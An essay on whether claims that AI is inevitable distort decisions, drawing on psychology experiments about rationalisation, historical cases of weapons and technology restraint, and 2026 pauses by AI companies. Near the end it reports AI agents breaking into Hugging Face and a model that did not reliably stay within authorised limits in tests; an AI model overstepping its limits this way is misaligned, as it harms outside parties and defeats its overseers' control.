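A third board would also have waited, but it deploys a chatbot because a supplier says that one in three of its patients will otherwise leave by spring. Nobody checks the claim, and the true figure is one in fifty. A trade-off is distorted if the people who made it would have decided differently, by their own values, had they corrected a factual error or considered an option they left out. This board's decision is distorted, as is a decision to wait if the board would have deployed the chatbot had it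 not greatly overestimated how often it fails. A decision that looks careless may still be sound if it doesn't depend on such an error or omission.

Outsiders can rarely ask decision-makers to choose again, so the most direct evidence they can get is how a company responds when it learns, after acting on a prediction, that the prediction was wrong. If a company lowers its safeguards because a rival is about to release a dangerous model, and the rival then doesn't, the company should restore them. If it keeps them low and offers a new reason, the rival was probably not the real reason. OpenAI does not say in its competitor rule that it would restore its safeguards if the rival improved. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor that adopts a clearly better protection at similar cost, which would raise its safeguards again.

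Unequal standards of proof are another sign. A decision-maker who demands measurements of the danger but takes somebody's word for the harm from delay has probably not compared the two. Without estimates from Hegseth, for example, outsiders cannot yet tell whether his ranking was mistaken or only different from theirs.

A limit that a company relaxes just before having to meet it also deserves a close look, but the timing alone doesn't show that the change was unjustified. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It first activated its safeguards at that level in the same month. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. If that is true, the change was reasonable. Evidence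 that Anthropic had privately thought insiders were a serious threat, and could not meet the older standard in time, would show that the change was unreasonable.

By this measure, the case against Anthropic's 2026 policy is unresolved. The company changed the rule before the situation it feared had arisen, published its reasons, and said which of its hopes had failed. These steps suggest a considered decision. The policy depends most on the factual premise that others would continue if Anthropic stopped, and that Anthropic's presence makes them safer. If evidence showed this to be wrong and Anthropic still kept the policy, the critics' case would be much stronger.

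An experiment could test whether claims of inevitability distort such decisions in general. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same file on an AI system's risks and benefits, including a 70 per cent chance that a rival will release a similar system first, and tell only one group that the technology is inevitable. That claim adds nothing to the estimates in the file, so if the group that heard it accepted a higher risk, the claim alone would have caused the difference.

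## What believing in inevitability does to judgement

Psychologists have run similar experiments on elections, university fees and traffic laws. Most tested whether people like an outcome more once they think it is coming. How likely an outcome is and how good it would be are separate questions. If a hospital board member learns that most hospitals will have a medical chatbot by next year, she has no reason to lower her estimate of how often the chatbot gives the wrong dose, unless she takes the other hospitals' choice as a sign of quality.

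### Liking what seems likely

For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each questionnaire began with a forecast, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections to within 1 per cent. Some people read that Al Gore would win by 51 per cent to 43, others that George W. Bush would win by the same margin, and the rest read one of three closer forecasts. Everyone then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, on a scale from 1 to 9.

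Republicans liked Bush more when he seemed likely to win, and disliked Gore less when Gore seemed likely to win. Democrats liked Gore less when he seemed likely to lose. They liked Bush slightly more when he seemed likely to win, though that result was weak enough to be chance. People who belonged to neither party showed no clear change.

Party loyalty still mattered far more than the forecast. The published statistics imply that, leaving aside the variation explained by other factors, party explained about 42 per cent of the variation in ratings of Bush and the forecast about 4 per cent.

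A forecast of votes also tells people how popular a candidate is, which could itself change their opinion of him. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was either an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. Students rated a very large increase as less bad when it was more likely, and a very large decrease as less good when it was less likely. The likelihood of a small change did not affect their ratings.

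The students did not need to feel certain. In a separate group of 183, those who read "80 per cent" rated the likelihood at an average of only 6.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.3 for those who read "20 per cent".

Kay and colleagues explain these results as *rationalisation*. People who expect an outcome they can't change make it easier to bear by deciding that it isn't so bad, or that they never much wanted the alternative. They do this only when they care about the outcome. An earlier study by the psychologists William and Claire McGuire had found no such effect for events such as more expensive sports tickets, perhaps because students did not care enough about ticket prices. Kay and colleagues offered this explanation after the fact, but they then tested it in their fees experiment, and the results supported it.

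The experiments also draw on system justification theory. According to ISSEP's *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, the theory's central idea is that people are motivated, often unconsciously, to defend existing social, economic and political arrangements. The experiments extend this idea to arrangements that people expect but do not yet have.

### Certain restrictions and avoidable ones

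Other research seems to show the opposite. People often value a freedom more when someone threatens to take it away, which psychologists call *reactance*. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposes that people rationalise a restriction if it is certain and resist it if they might still avoid it.

In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect only if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, the second liked lower limits more (a standardised coefficient of 0.26, where 0 means no effect). The third liked them less (−0.18), though this result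 narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects were about 0.4 in size among students who drove often, and neither appeared among those who seldom drove.

Laurin and colleagues told 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Among those told about the American ban, people who thought it was certain cared less about using their phones at the wheel, while people who thought it could still be avoided cared more. A very likely ban provoked about as much resistance as a somewhat likely one. The Indian ban didn't change attitudes, as it should have if people were inferring that a law certain to pass must be a good one.

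If this carries over to AI, someone who wants the public to accept a system benefits from overstating how certain its adoption is. Saying that medical chatbots "will very probably spread" may be accurate but could make listeners resist, while saying that "nobody can stop them" could make listeners give in. However, Laurin and colleagues think that some restrictions are too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, even when they are certain. Their example is a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages.

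The two papers' findings partly conflict. The Stanford students rationalised a fee increase that was 80 per cent likely, while Laurin's participants resisted a ban that was very likely. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin suggests that wanting something more can motivate people to fight for it, which is useful only if they might win. This may explain the difference, since students had little hope of overruling the trustees but officials could still vote down a traffic law. But it does not explain why voters in 2000 rationalised the result of an election they could still influence.

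The experiments on restrictions were also small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. A study with 25 people per group would detect a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations, a fairly typical size in social psychology, less than a third of the time. When it did detect the difference, it would usually overestimate its size.

### Before and after a rule takes effect

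Laurin later studied real changes. Her *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, one of which she preregistered, meaning that she recorded her plan in advance. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* describes all three:

- San Franciscans who answered a survey after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began thought it less inconvenient, and less of a threat to people's rights, than those who answered the day before.
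- Laurin asked 248 Canadian smokers twice how often they smoked in places that a new ban would cover. Those who answered the second survey before the ban gave the same figure as before. Those who answered after it began gave a lower figure for their past smoking than they had originally reported.
- Among 621 Americans, people were nearly twice as likely to report a more positive view of Donald Trump just after his inauguration in 2017 as in the month before it. Even people who disliked him became slightly more positive.

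The smoking study is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a decision-maker's judgement, because the smokers seem to have changed their account of a fact, not just their preferences. Laurin thinks they misremembered so that the ban would seem less of a loss, but they may also have been reluctant to admit to something that had just become illegal.

Laurin concludes that people rationalise a situation most once it feels like an immediate part of their lives. If so, people should rationalise an AI system more once it arrives than when it is only forecast. A hospital that installs a chatbot for a trial may then find it harder to judge the trial impartially.

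Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm found the same pattern but explained it differently in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (2025). According to Böhm's seminar abstract, *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, they used survey data from 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with 4,629 participants. Becker (2025) writes in the press release that half the participants in the experiments read that a measure such as a speed limit or a meat tax was about to start, and half read that it had been in force for a year. People objected much more to measures that had not yet started.

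Granulo and colleagues think people notice their own losses while a change is under way, and the benefits to society once it is over. They also found that people objected less to a coming measure if they read about its benefits first. The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* points out that the researchers did not account for trust in government, which might affect how much people resist.

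If people rationalise, a public that has accepted a harmful AI system may be deceiving itself. But if people only stop exaggerating their losses, their later opinion may be the better one. They may also find that a change is less bad than they feared. A rise in approval after a system arrives is therefore not enough to show that people's judgement is distorted.

Kay and colleagues based their explanation of rationalisation partly on *cognitive dissonance*, the idea that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and change their beliefs to reduce it. In a classic test, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their minds more than those who had no choice. *When Replication Fails* (2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat this test, which did not find the predicted result.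 This is a reason for caution about the theory, but it does not directly contradict the experiments on fees or speed limits, because participants had not caused the outcomes in those experiments. Kay was also a co-author of the 2012 experiments and Laurin led both later projects, so the results from Granulo's separate group are useful support for the basic pattern, though not evidence that rationalisation causes it.

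### What rivals are doing

Unlike a claim about fees or elections, a claim about a rival can be a good reason to change one's mind. Someone who would accept autonomous weapons only as a defence against an enemy's autonomous weapons should support them more when she learns that the enemy has some.

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how the American public's opposition to autonomous weapons changes with the circumstances. He says in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people's moral qualms go away if adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. Horowitz (2016) writes more cautiously in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that support rises when people read that the weapons are more necessary, for instance because they would protect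 American troops.

In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter criticised the experiment. Without any added information, 48 per cent of Horowitz's participants opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and the rest were unsure. Carpenter pointed out that half still opposed the weapons after reading that they were necessary and effective. If the questions were comparable, that information did not reduce opposition, and any new supporters had previously been unsure. The claim that moral qualms "go away" is therefore too strong.

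Carpenter also objects that Horowitz gave people only reasons to support the weapons, and never told them, for example, that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians. Horowitz replies that he wanted to test how firm the opposition was, and that he too would expect bad news about the weapons to increase it. His method can test whether a claim of necessity changes opinion, but it cannot show how people would respond after hearing both sides. Carpenter cites a similar problem with polls on drone strikes. The researcher Sarah Kreps found that support fell when pollsters stopped assuming in their questions that the strikes were legal and effective. Pollsters could inflate support in the same way by assuming in a question that a rival is about to deploy a weapon.

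These experiments do not show whether a rival's progress distorts judgement. To find out, researchers could ask the same people how often they expect the weapon to hit the wrong target. A rival's programme is no evidence about the reliability of an American weapon, so people who became more confident in the weapon after hearing about the rival would be making a mistake.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

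*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a more recent survey that covers more than autonomous weapons. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were. These ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units with no human involved. That system had the least support in every country.

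People who expected AI to benefit society supported its military use most strongly, and people who were more willing to use military force also supported it more. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, although Jungherr and his co-authors had predicted the opposite before they collected the data. They suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity because they think AI is dangerous.

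This would fit the race argument, but the survey had no question about whether military AI was necessary or inevitable. Its questions about risk covered lost jobs, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to human existence, but not weapons failing. Someone who believes AI is extremely powerful might agree that it poses all of these risks and also want her own army to have it, without believing that a rival leaves it no choice. Since the survey only measured opinions and did not change them, it can't show whether fear of AI causes support for military AI.

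Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, as one would expect if they felt threatened. But in the United Kingdom and the United States, people who *trusted* the United States were also more supportive, so a sense of threat can't be the whole explanation. Jungherr and colleagues also cite earlier work, including a study by Matthew DiGiuseppe and co-authors, as evidence that people who perceive more threat are more willing to support the use of force, defence spending and new military technology. But people can feel threatened by a rival without believing that its next weapon is certain to arrive.

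### What people choose when safety is on offer

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a *conjoint experiment*, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between proposals for regulating AI that put either innovation or safety first, relied on either governments or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. These features varied between proposals so that the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

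Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win. In choices between two proposals, they won roughly 56 per cent of the time, and other proposals won 44 per cent. This preference was about four times as strong as either of the other two preferences, and it was similar for AI in workplaces, policing and war. People in every country studied preferred safety, though the result in China could be due to chance. People who thought AI was riskier preferred safety more strongly.

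People who fear AI are more supportive of its military use in one survey, and want regulation to put safety first in the other. These views are compatible. A person could want her army to use AI to find supply routes and also want strict rules about how it does so. She could also want every country to follow strict rules, and want her own to be well armed in case others don't.

None of the proposals shown to Lundgren and Tallberg's participants said that a rival would gain from safety, so they could prefer it without apparently giving anything up. The results are therefore good evidence that people want safe AI, but weak evidence that they would still choose safety if they believed it meant losing a war. Participants from the countries that matter most to the race were also the least keen on international rules. Chinese participants preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear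 preference. A better test would add a third piece of information to each choice, telling some participants that a rival had agreed to the same rules and others that it had refused.

### Decisions with only one option

The experiments measured opinions, but Paul Nutt, a management scholar at Ohio State University, spent decades studying real decisions in companies, hospitals and public bodies. He concluded that about half of them failed. Chip and Dan Heath's *Decisive* (2013) describes his study of 168 decisions, in which only 29 per cent of the organisations considered more than one option. In the long run, 52 per cent of decisions about whether to adopt a single plan failed, compared with 32 per cent of decisions between two or more options.

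This seems to support the advice to compare a chatbot with a nurses' telephone line. But Nutt did not assign organisations to consider one option or several, so something else could explain the gap. Suppose hard decisions fail 60 per cent of the time and easy ones 20 per cent, however many options an organisation considers. Suppose also that organisations tend to consider only one option when a problem is hard, perhaps because they are short of time.

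| Decisions | Share that are hard | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option | 80% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% | 52% |
| Two or more options | 30% | 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% | 32% |

These invented figures reproduce Nutt's result exactly, even though in them looking for a second option has no benefit. In reality, looking for one probably explains part of the result, since an organisation can't choose a better plan that it never considered.

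Nutt also judged success largely by whether an organisation put a decision into practice and kept to it. By that standard, a hospital's decision to use a dangerous chatbot would count as a success if the hospital kept using it for years. His figures are a reason to look for alternatives, which often takes little effort, but they are weak evidence about safety. They also don't show why managers looked at only one option, and a belief that the plan was inevitable is only one possible reason.

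### From students to officials

None of these studies tested whether people given the same facts about an AI system judge differently when they are also told it is inevitable. The argument that such claims distort decisions about AI therefore rests on experiments about other topics, whose participants were mostly students and members of the public.

Officials who work on AI may be harder to influence than the public. Horowitz notes that most people know little about autonomous weapons and may have no settled opinion of them, so the way someone presents the subject can easily change their answers. An officer who has read test reports knows more about these weapons and may also have different values. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found that military personnel and veterans opposed them more than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed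 them most. Troops may think differently now that AI-assisted targeting has become common in war.

Lundgren and Tallberg, by contrast, found that people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. These people don't write AI policy, but they are more like the officials who write it than students are. If officials share their preferences, a survey of the public will overestimate how strongly officials would favour safety, even when nobody mentions a race.

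Officials and executives may also be more prone to rationalise than the students in the experiments by Kay and by Laurin, who did so only when the outcome mattered to them. An executive may have her career and her company's survival at stake, and she hears from colleagues for years that AI is inevitable, rather than once in a questionnaire. Unlike the students, she has to answer for what happens, which could make her check the claim more carefully or make her more eager to believe that she had no choice.

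Researchers could test whether believing in inevitability changes officials' judgement by telling only some of them that a system is inevitable. Laurin's results suggest adding a third group, who read that the system is very likely but not certain to arrive. About 100 officials in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two groups. The researchers should ask officials how often they expect the system to fail, as well as whether they would approve it, because its arrival date has no bearing on how often it fails.

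## Technologies that were called unstoppable

An official told that an AI system is coming anyway may reasonably ask how often such forecasts come true. Counting the correct ones is not enough to answer this, because a forecast can help make itself come true by changing what people do.

### How a forecast makes itself true

The American sociologist Robert Merton named this effect in 1948. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* describes a sound bank in 1932 that fails because a rumour spreads that it is failing. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank can't repay everyone at once. The people who spread the rumour can then point to the closed bank as proof that they were right. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He also gives the example of war. Two countries that think war is inevitable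 can fall into a security dilemma and so help to bring it about.

The same thing can happen with a risky technology. Suppose ten companies could build a certain AI system. Two will build it whatever happens, and each of the other eight will build it only if it expects at least five companies to do so. If everyone expects two companies to build it, only two do, and if everyone expects ten, all ten do. Either forecast comes true, so the fact that ten companies built the system doesn't show that this was inevitable. It would have been close to inevitable if nine of the ten had been determined to build it from the start, because those nine would have built it even if everyone had expected only two to.

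Outsiders seldom find out what companies would have done if they had expected something else, but Merton described a case where this became clearer. White trade unionists in the United States excluded black workers because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Many excluded workers did break strikes, since employers offered them few other jobs. When unions in some industries began to admit black workers, strikebreaking by them virtually disappeared there, which showed that the unions' belief had helped cause the strikebreaking that seemed to confirm it.

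A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy". In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Nobody can prove that such warnings caused the treaty, but they were part of the case for it. Some people who say that AI will certainly end in disaster may hope that their warnings will help prevent it.

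### Missile accuracy

Nuclear missiles became far more accurate during the Cold War. Half the warheads from the first Minuteman missiles, which the United States deployed in 1962, would have landed more than about two kilometres from their targets. For the MX missile of 1986, the figure was roughly 100 metres. A warhead that landed two kilometres off target could still destroy a city, but a missile in a concrete silo could survive the explosion. Greater accuracy therefore made a surprise attack on an enemy's missiles more tempting.

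In *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays, the sociologist of technology MacKenzie (1996) says that some people opposed greater accuracy for this reason but felt unable to fight it, because they assumed that it was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it. Their failure to fight it helped make it possible.

Other factors may have mattered more than fatalism. The US Air Force wanted accurate missiles, and some people who worried about them spoke out. In 1977 President Carter proposed a package that included a limit of six test flights a year for intercontinental missiles. The limit would have made the missiles harder to improve, but the Soviet Union rejected the package. The rejection is some evidence that the fatalists judged the politics correctly.

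In *Inventing Accuracy*, his longer history of missile guidance, MacKenzie also denies that accuracy was a natural result of technical progress. Civil aviation supports his view. Airlines used similar guidance equipment, but once it was accurate enough to take an airliner across an ocean, its makers worked mainly on cost and reliability.

MacKenzie's evidence that belief can drive a trend is clearer for supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed on how fast the machines would improve, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of one machine, the ETA10, told MacKenzie he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him to expect chips about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once. The forecast also discouraged designers from aiming for more than the expected speed,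 which would have cost more and been more likely to fail. An AI company that plans its next model to stay on a published trend line helps continue the trend in the same way.

MacKenzie doesn't think that expecting a technology to advance is enough to make it advance. In the 1960s people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they had for decades, but they were wrong.

### Five technologies compared

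The table compares five technologies that somebody wanted and somebody else tried to stop.

| Technology | Who thought it could not be stopped | Who wanted it | What stopped or slowed it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners in the United States | Much of the aviation industry | Aircraft makers and three presidents | Congress ended the funding in 1971 | 55 years so far |
| Human reproductive cloning | Some biologists and fertility doctors | A few doctors, their patients and a religious sect | Bans, danger to the child and weak demand | 29 years so far, with no confirmed birth |
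| Blinding laser weapons | Few people, though many doubted that a ban was possible | Arms developers in several countries | A treaty agreed in 1995 | 31 years so far |
| Soviet biological weapons | Soviet officials who assumed that the United States would cheat | The Soviet armed forces | The 1972 treaty did not stop them | The programme went on for about 20 years |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning | Some naval officers | Navies whose enemies depended on imports | Treaty rules of 1930 and 1936 | Until war began in 1939 |

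Supporters of an American supersonic airliner used the race argument, and they were right that other countries would build one but wrong that the United States had to. When Kennedy announced the American programme in 1963, Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on its own airliner. Supporters warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding the programme, after opponents had objected to the cost, the noise of sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer. The rivals went ahead but gained little. Only two airlines ever bought Concorde, and it stopped flying in 2003.

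Economics explains much of this restraint, however. If Concorde had been very profitable, American companies would probably have tried again to build a supersonic airliner. The restraint may also be ending, since Trump ordered regulators in June 2025 to lift the ban on civil supersonic flight over land.

Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Four years later, the American fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos said that the genie was out of the bottle. He argued that somebody would soon clone a human being, and that it had better be responsible people like him. A quarter of a century later, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child. Many countries have banned human cloning, but it is hard to tell how much the bans achieved, because there were other reasons not to try it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so a doctor who tried to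 clone people would have expected many miscarriages and sick babies. Most infertile couples also had better options.

Such restraint can easily fail, as it did with a related technology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before their birth. He needed only a small team, and he went ahead although scientists around the world thought this much too dangerous. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but the twins had already been born.

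### How governments gave up blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is the clearest success among the weapons cases. Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked on the ban for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring such weapons illegal in 1986, when most governments thought they were science fiction. Experts who knew about the weapons had reason to doubt that a ban was possible. According to a legal memorandum in the ICRC's casebook, governments had considered limits on laser weapons for fifteen years without accepting any. Opponents also argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing him.

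By 1995 blinding laser weapons were nearly ready. A Chinese company, Norinco, was advertising one at an arms fair as a way to injure an enemy's eyes. Human Rights Watch (1995) reported that the United States approved a contract on 31 August for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser. The next day, the US defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently and said he would support a treaty. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, calls this a "stunning reversal" of a policy that had lasted 22 years.

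Doswald-Beck credits Human Rights Watch, which had published a report on the American systems in May, and members of Congress, 51 of whom signed a letter to the defence secretary in July. She also thinks it helped that the weapons were about to go on sale, because governments could no longer regard the problem as distant. In her account, the technology's progress made governments more willing to stop it. This is relevant to AI because people often say that a technology is too advanced to stop.

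Governments adopted the treaty on blinding laser weapons in October 1995, and lagen.nu's *CCW Protocol (IV) on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) lists 130 parties. When it came into force, the ICRC said it was the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before anyone deployed it on the battlefield, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). That claim may be slightly overstated, because Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reports that the ICRC regarded an American soldier blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991 as one of the first known victims.

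The treaty also requires little of the countries that joined. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that it has no inspection system and does not forbid them to develop or stockpile the weapons. The armed forces kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs and which Perry called "absolutely vital". The ban is therefore good evidence that states can give up a weapon they are about to buy, but weaker evidence that they would give up one they think they need to win.

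### When the limits failed

States have broken limits on weapons they valued more. Shortly before the First World War, the retired British admiral John Fisher warned that submarines would sink merchant ships without warning, because a submarine has no room for prisoners and no spare sailors to take over a captured ship. Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, did not believe a civilised power would do this, but Germany did in 1915.

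After the First World War, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until the people aboard were safe, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Germany accepted the rule in 1936. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany in 1939, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The submarine's captain said he had mistaken it for an armed ship. Germany at first ordered its crews to follow the rule, but had largely abandoned it within about a year. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made it dangerous for a submarine to surface and give a warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg, the judges took the British and American conduct into account and did not base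 Admiral Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules.

Fisher's claim of inevitability was correct, and he had given a reason that people could check, which was that the rule took away most of the submarine's advantage. Countries that had obeyed the rule when it put them at no disadvantage abandoned it as soon as obeying it might mean losing.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons completely but did not provide for inspections, so the Soviet Union was able to sign it and then expand its weapons programme in secret. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a leading Soviet scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin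 admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

This is the strongest example for people who say that a rival will cheat. It also shows how that belief can be self-fulfilling, because former Soviet officials have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The United States was not attacked for keeping its word, but it already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. A country that depended on the banned weapon for its security would have taken a much greater risk.

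### Counting the technologies nobody built

Five selected cases can't show how often restraint works. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects a broader set. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons states built and the arms control that failed, while abandoned projects get little attention. When people do hear of an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

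Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that spread radioactive dust, weather control in the Vietnam War, and a Soviet computer network that might have become an early internet. Elsewhere, he says he has gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis.

That number doesn't give a success rate, because Maas was searching for cases of restraint. If governments and companies had seriously considered 200 such technologies, 160 cases would mean they held back 80 per cent of the time. If they had considered 5,000, the rate would be about 3 per cent. Nobody has a list of all the dangerous technologies that somebody wanted and could have built, and making one would be hard because failures to hold back are much easier to find than cases of restraint.

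Some of the cases may also not count as restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range. In England, inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. This shows a technology can be delayed by accident, but offers little guidance on how to delay one deliberately.

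The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are stronger evidence. Maas counts about 31 to 38 programmes that states pursued or considered, most of which they gave up. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Nuclear weapons work and many governments wanted them, so uselessness can't explain every case. But many of these states had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, or came under heavy pressure from one. AI has no obvious equivalent, unless a leading country offered to share its systems with others in return for restraint.

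### Why AI is harder to hold back

Maas thinks states and companies found it easier to abandon a project unilaterally when it would take many years to produce a return, had no profitable uses along the way, belonged to a single institution, or disgusted the public. He does not claim that this history offers a plan for AI. A nuclear-powered aircraft earns nothing until it can fly, while partial progress toward powerful AI produces chatbots and coding tools that people already pay for.

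Agreements between rivals also need a way to check compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another that looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. There is no such test for AI, because researchers can only partly interpret what happens inside a model, not well enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

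Fujimoto and Benz also repeat three differences noted by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The second difference is weaker than it sounds because, although software is easy to copy, training a frontier model takes buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are easier to find than a biological laboratory. Inspectors might therefore be able to check whether a large training run is under way long before they can check whether a model is safe.

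Even mature arms control can lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2023 Senator Blumenthal predicted that AI companies would not pause, and for three years he was right. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

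OpenAI stopped again in September, when it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. It later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news service 第一财经. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

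Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies wrote an open letter in July. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and told the BBC that there was a strong chance everyone could die if AI development did not slow down. Days later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him arguing that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

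On 30 November Amodei published a second part. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) gives more detail:

- The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on security by January.
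- No safety incident caused it. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed higher standards than it could yet meet.
- Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following.
- Smaller research projects continue, and will make up for some of the lost time.

*AI两巨头同时给大模型踩刹车，为紧急避险也为垄断获利？* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, says that Anthropic and OpenAI both announced delays to their next models that day. The more detailed reports describe a new delay only at Anthropic, while OpenAI disclosed more about its September pause.

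These events refute the strongest version of the claim, that competition makes any pause impossible. Two of the leading companies stopped important work for weeks, and one withheld a model it had planned to sell. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause in February, partly because rivals might continue, yet it delayed in November without waiting for them. Investors did not punish it either. Its shares, which had been on sale to the public for less than two weeks, rose 16 per cent that day. (A broker recommended them and MSCI added the company to a stock index on the same day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.)

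But six weeks is only about a ninth of an extra year, the shorter of Amodei's two periods. A leading company may be able to delay that long and keep its lead, so the delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it. OpenAI's pauses also followed serious failures by its own agents, so they don't show that it would hold back working systems for the public good.

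### Trump's refusal and Beijing's answer

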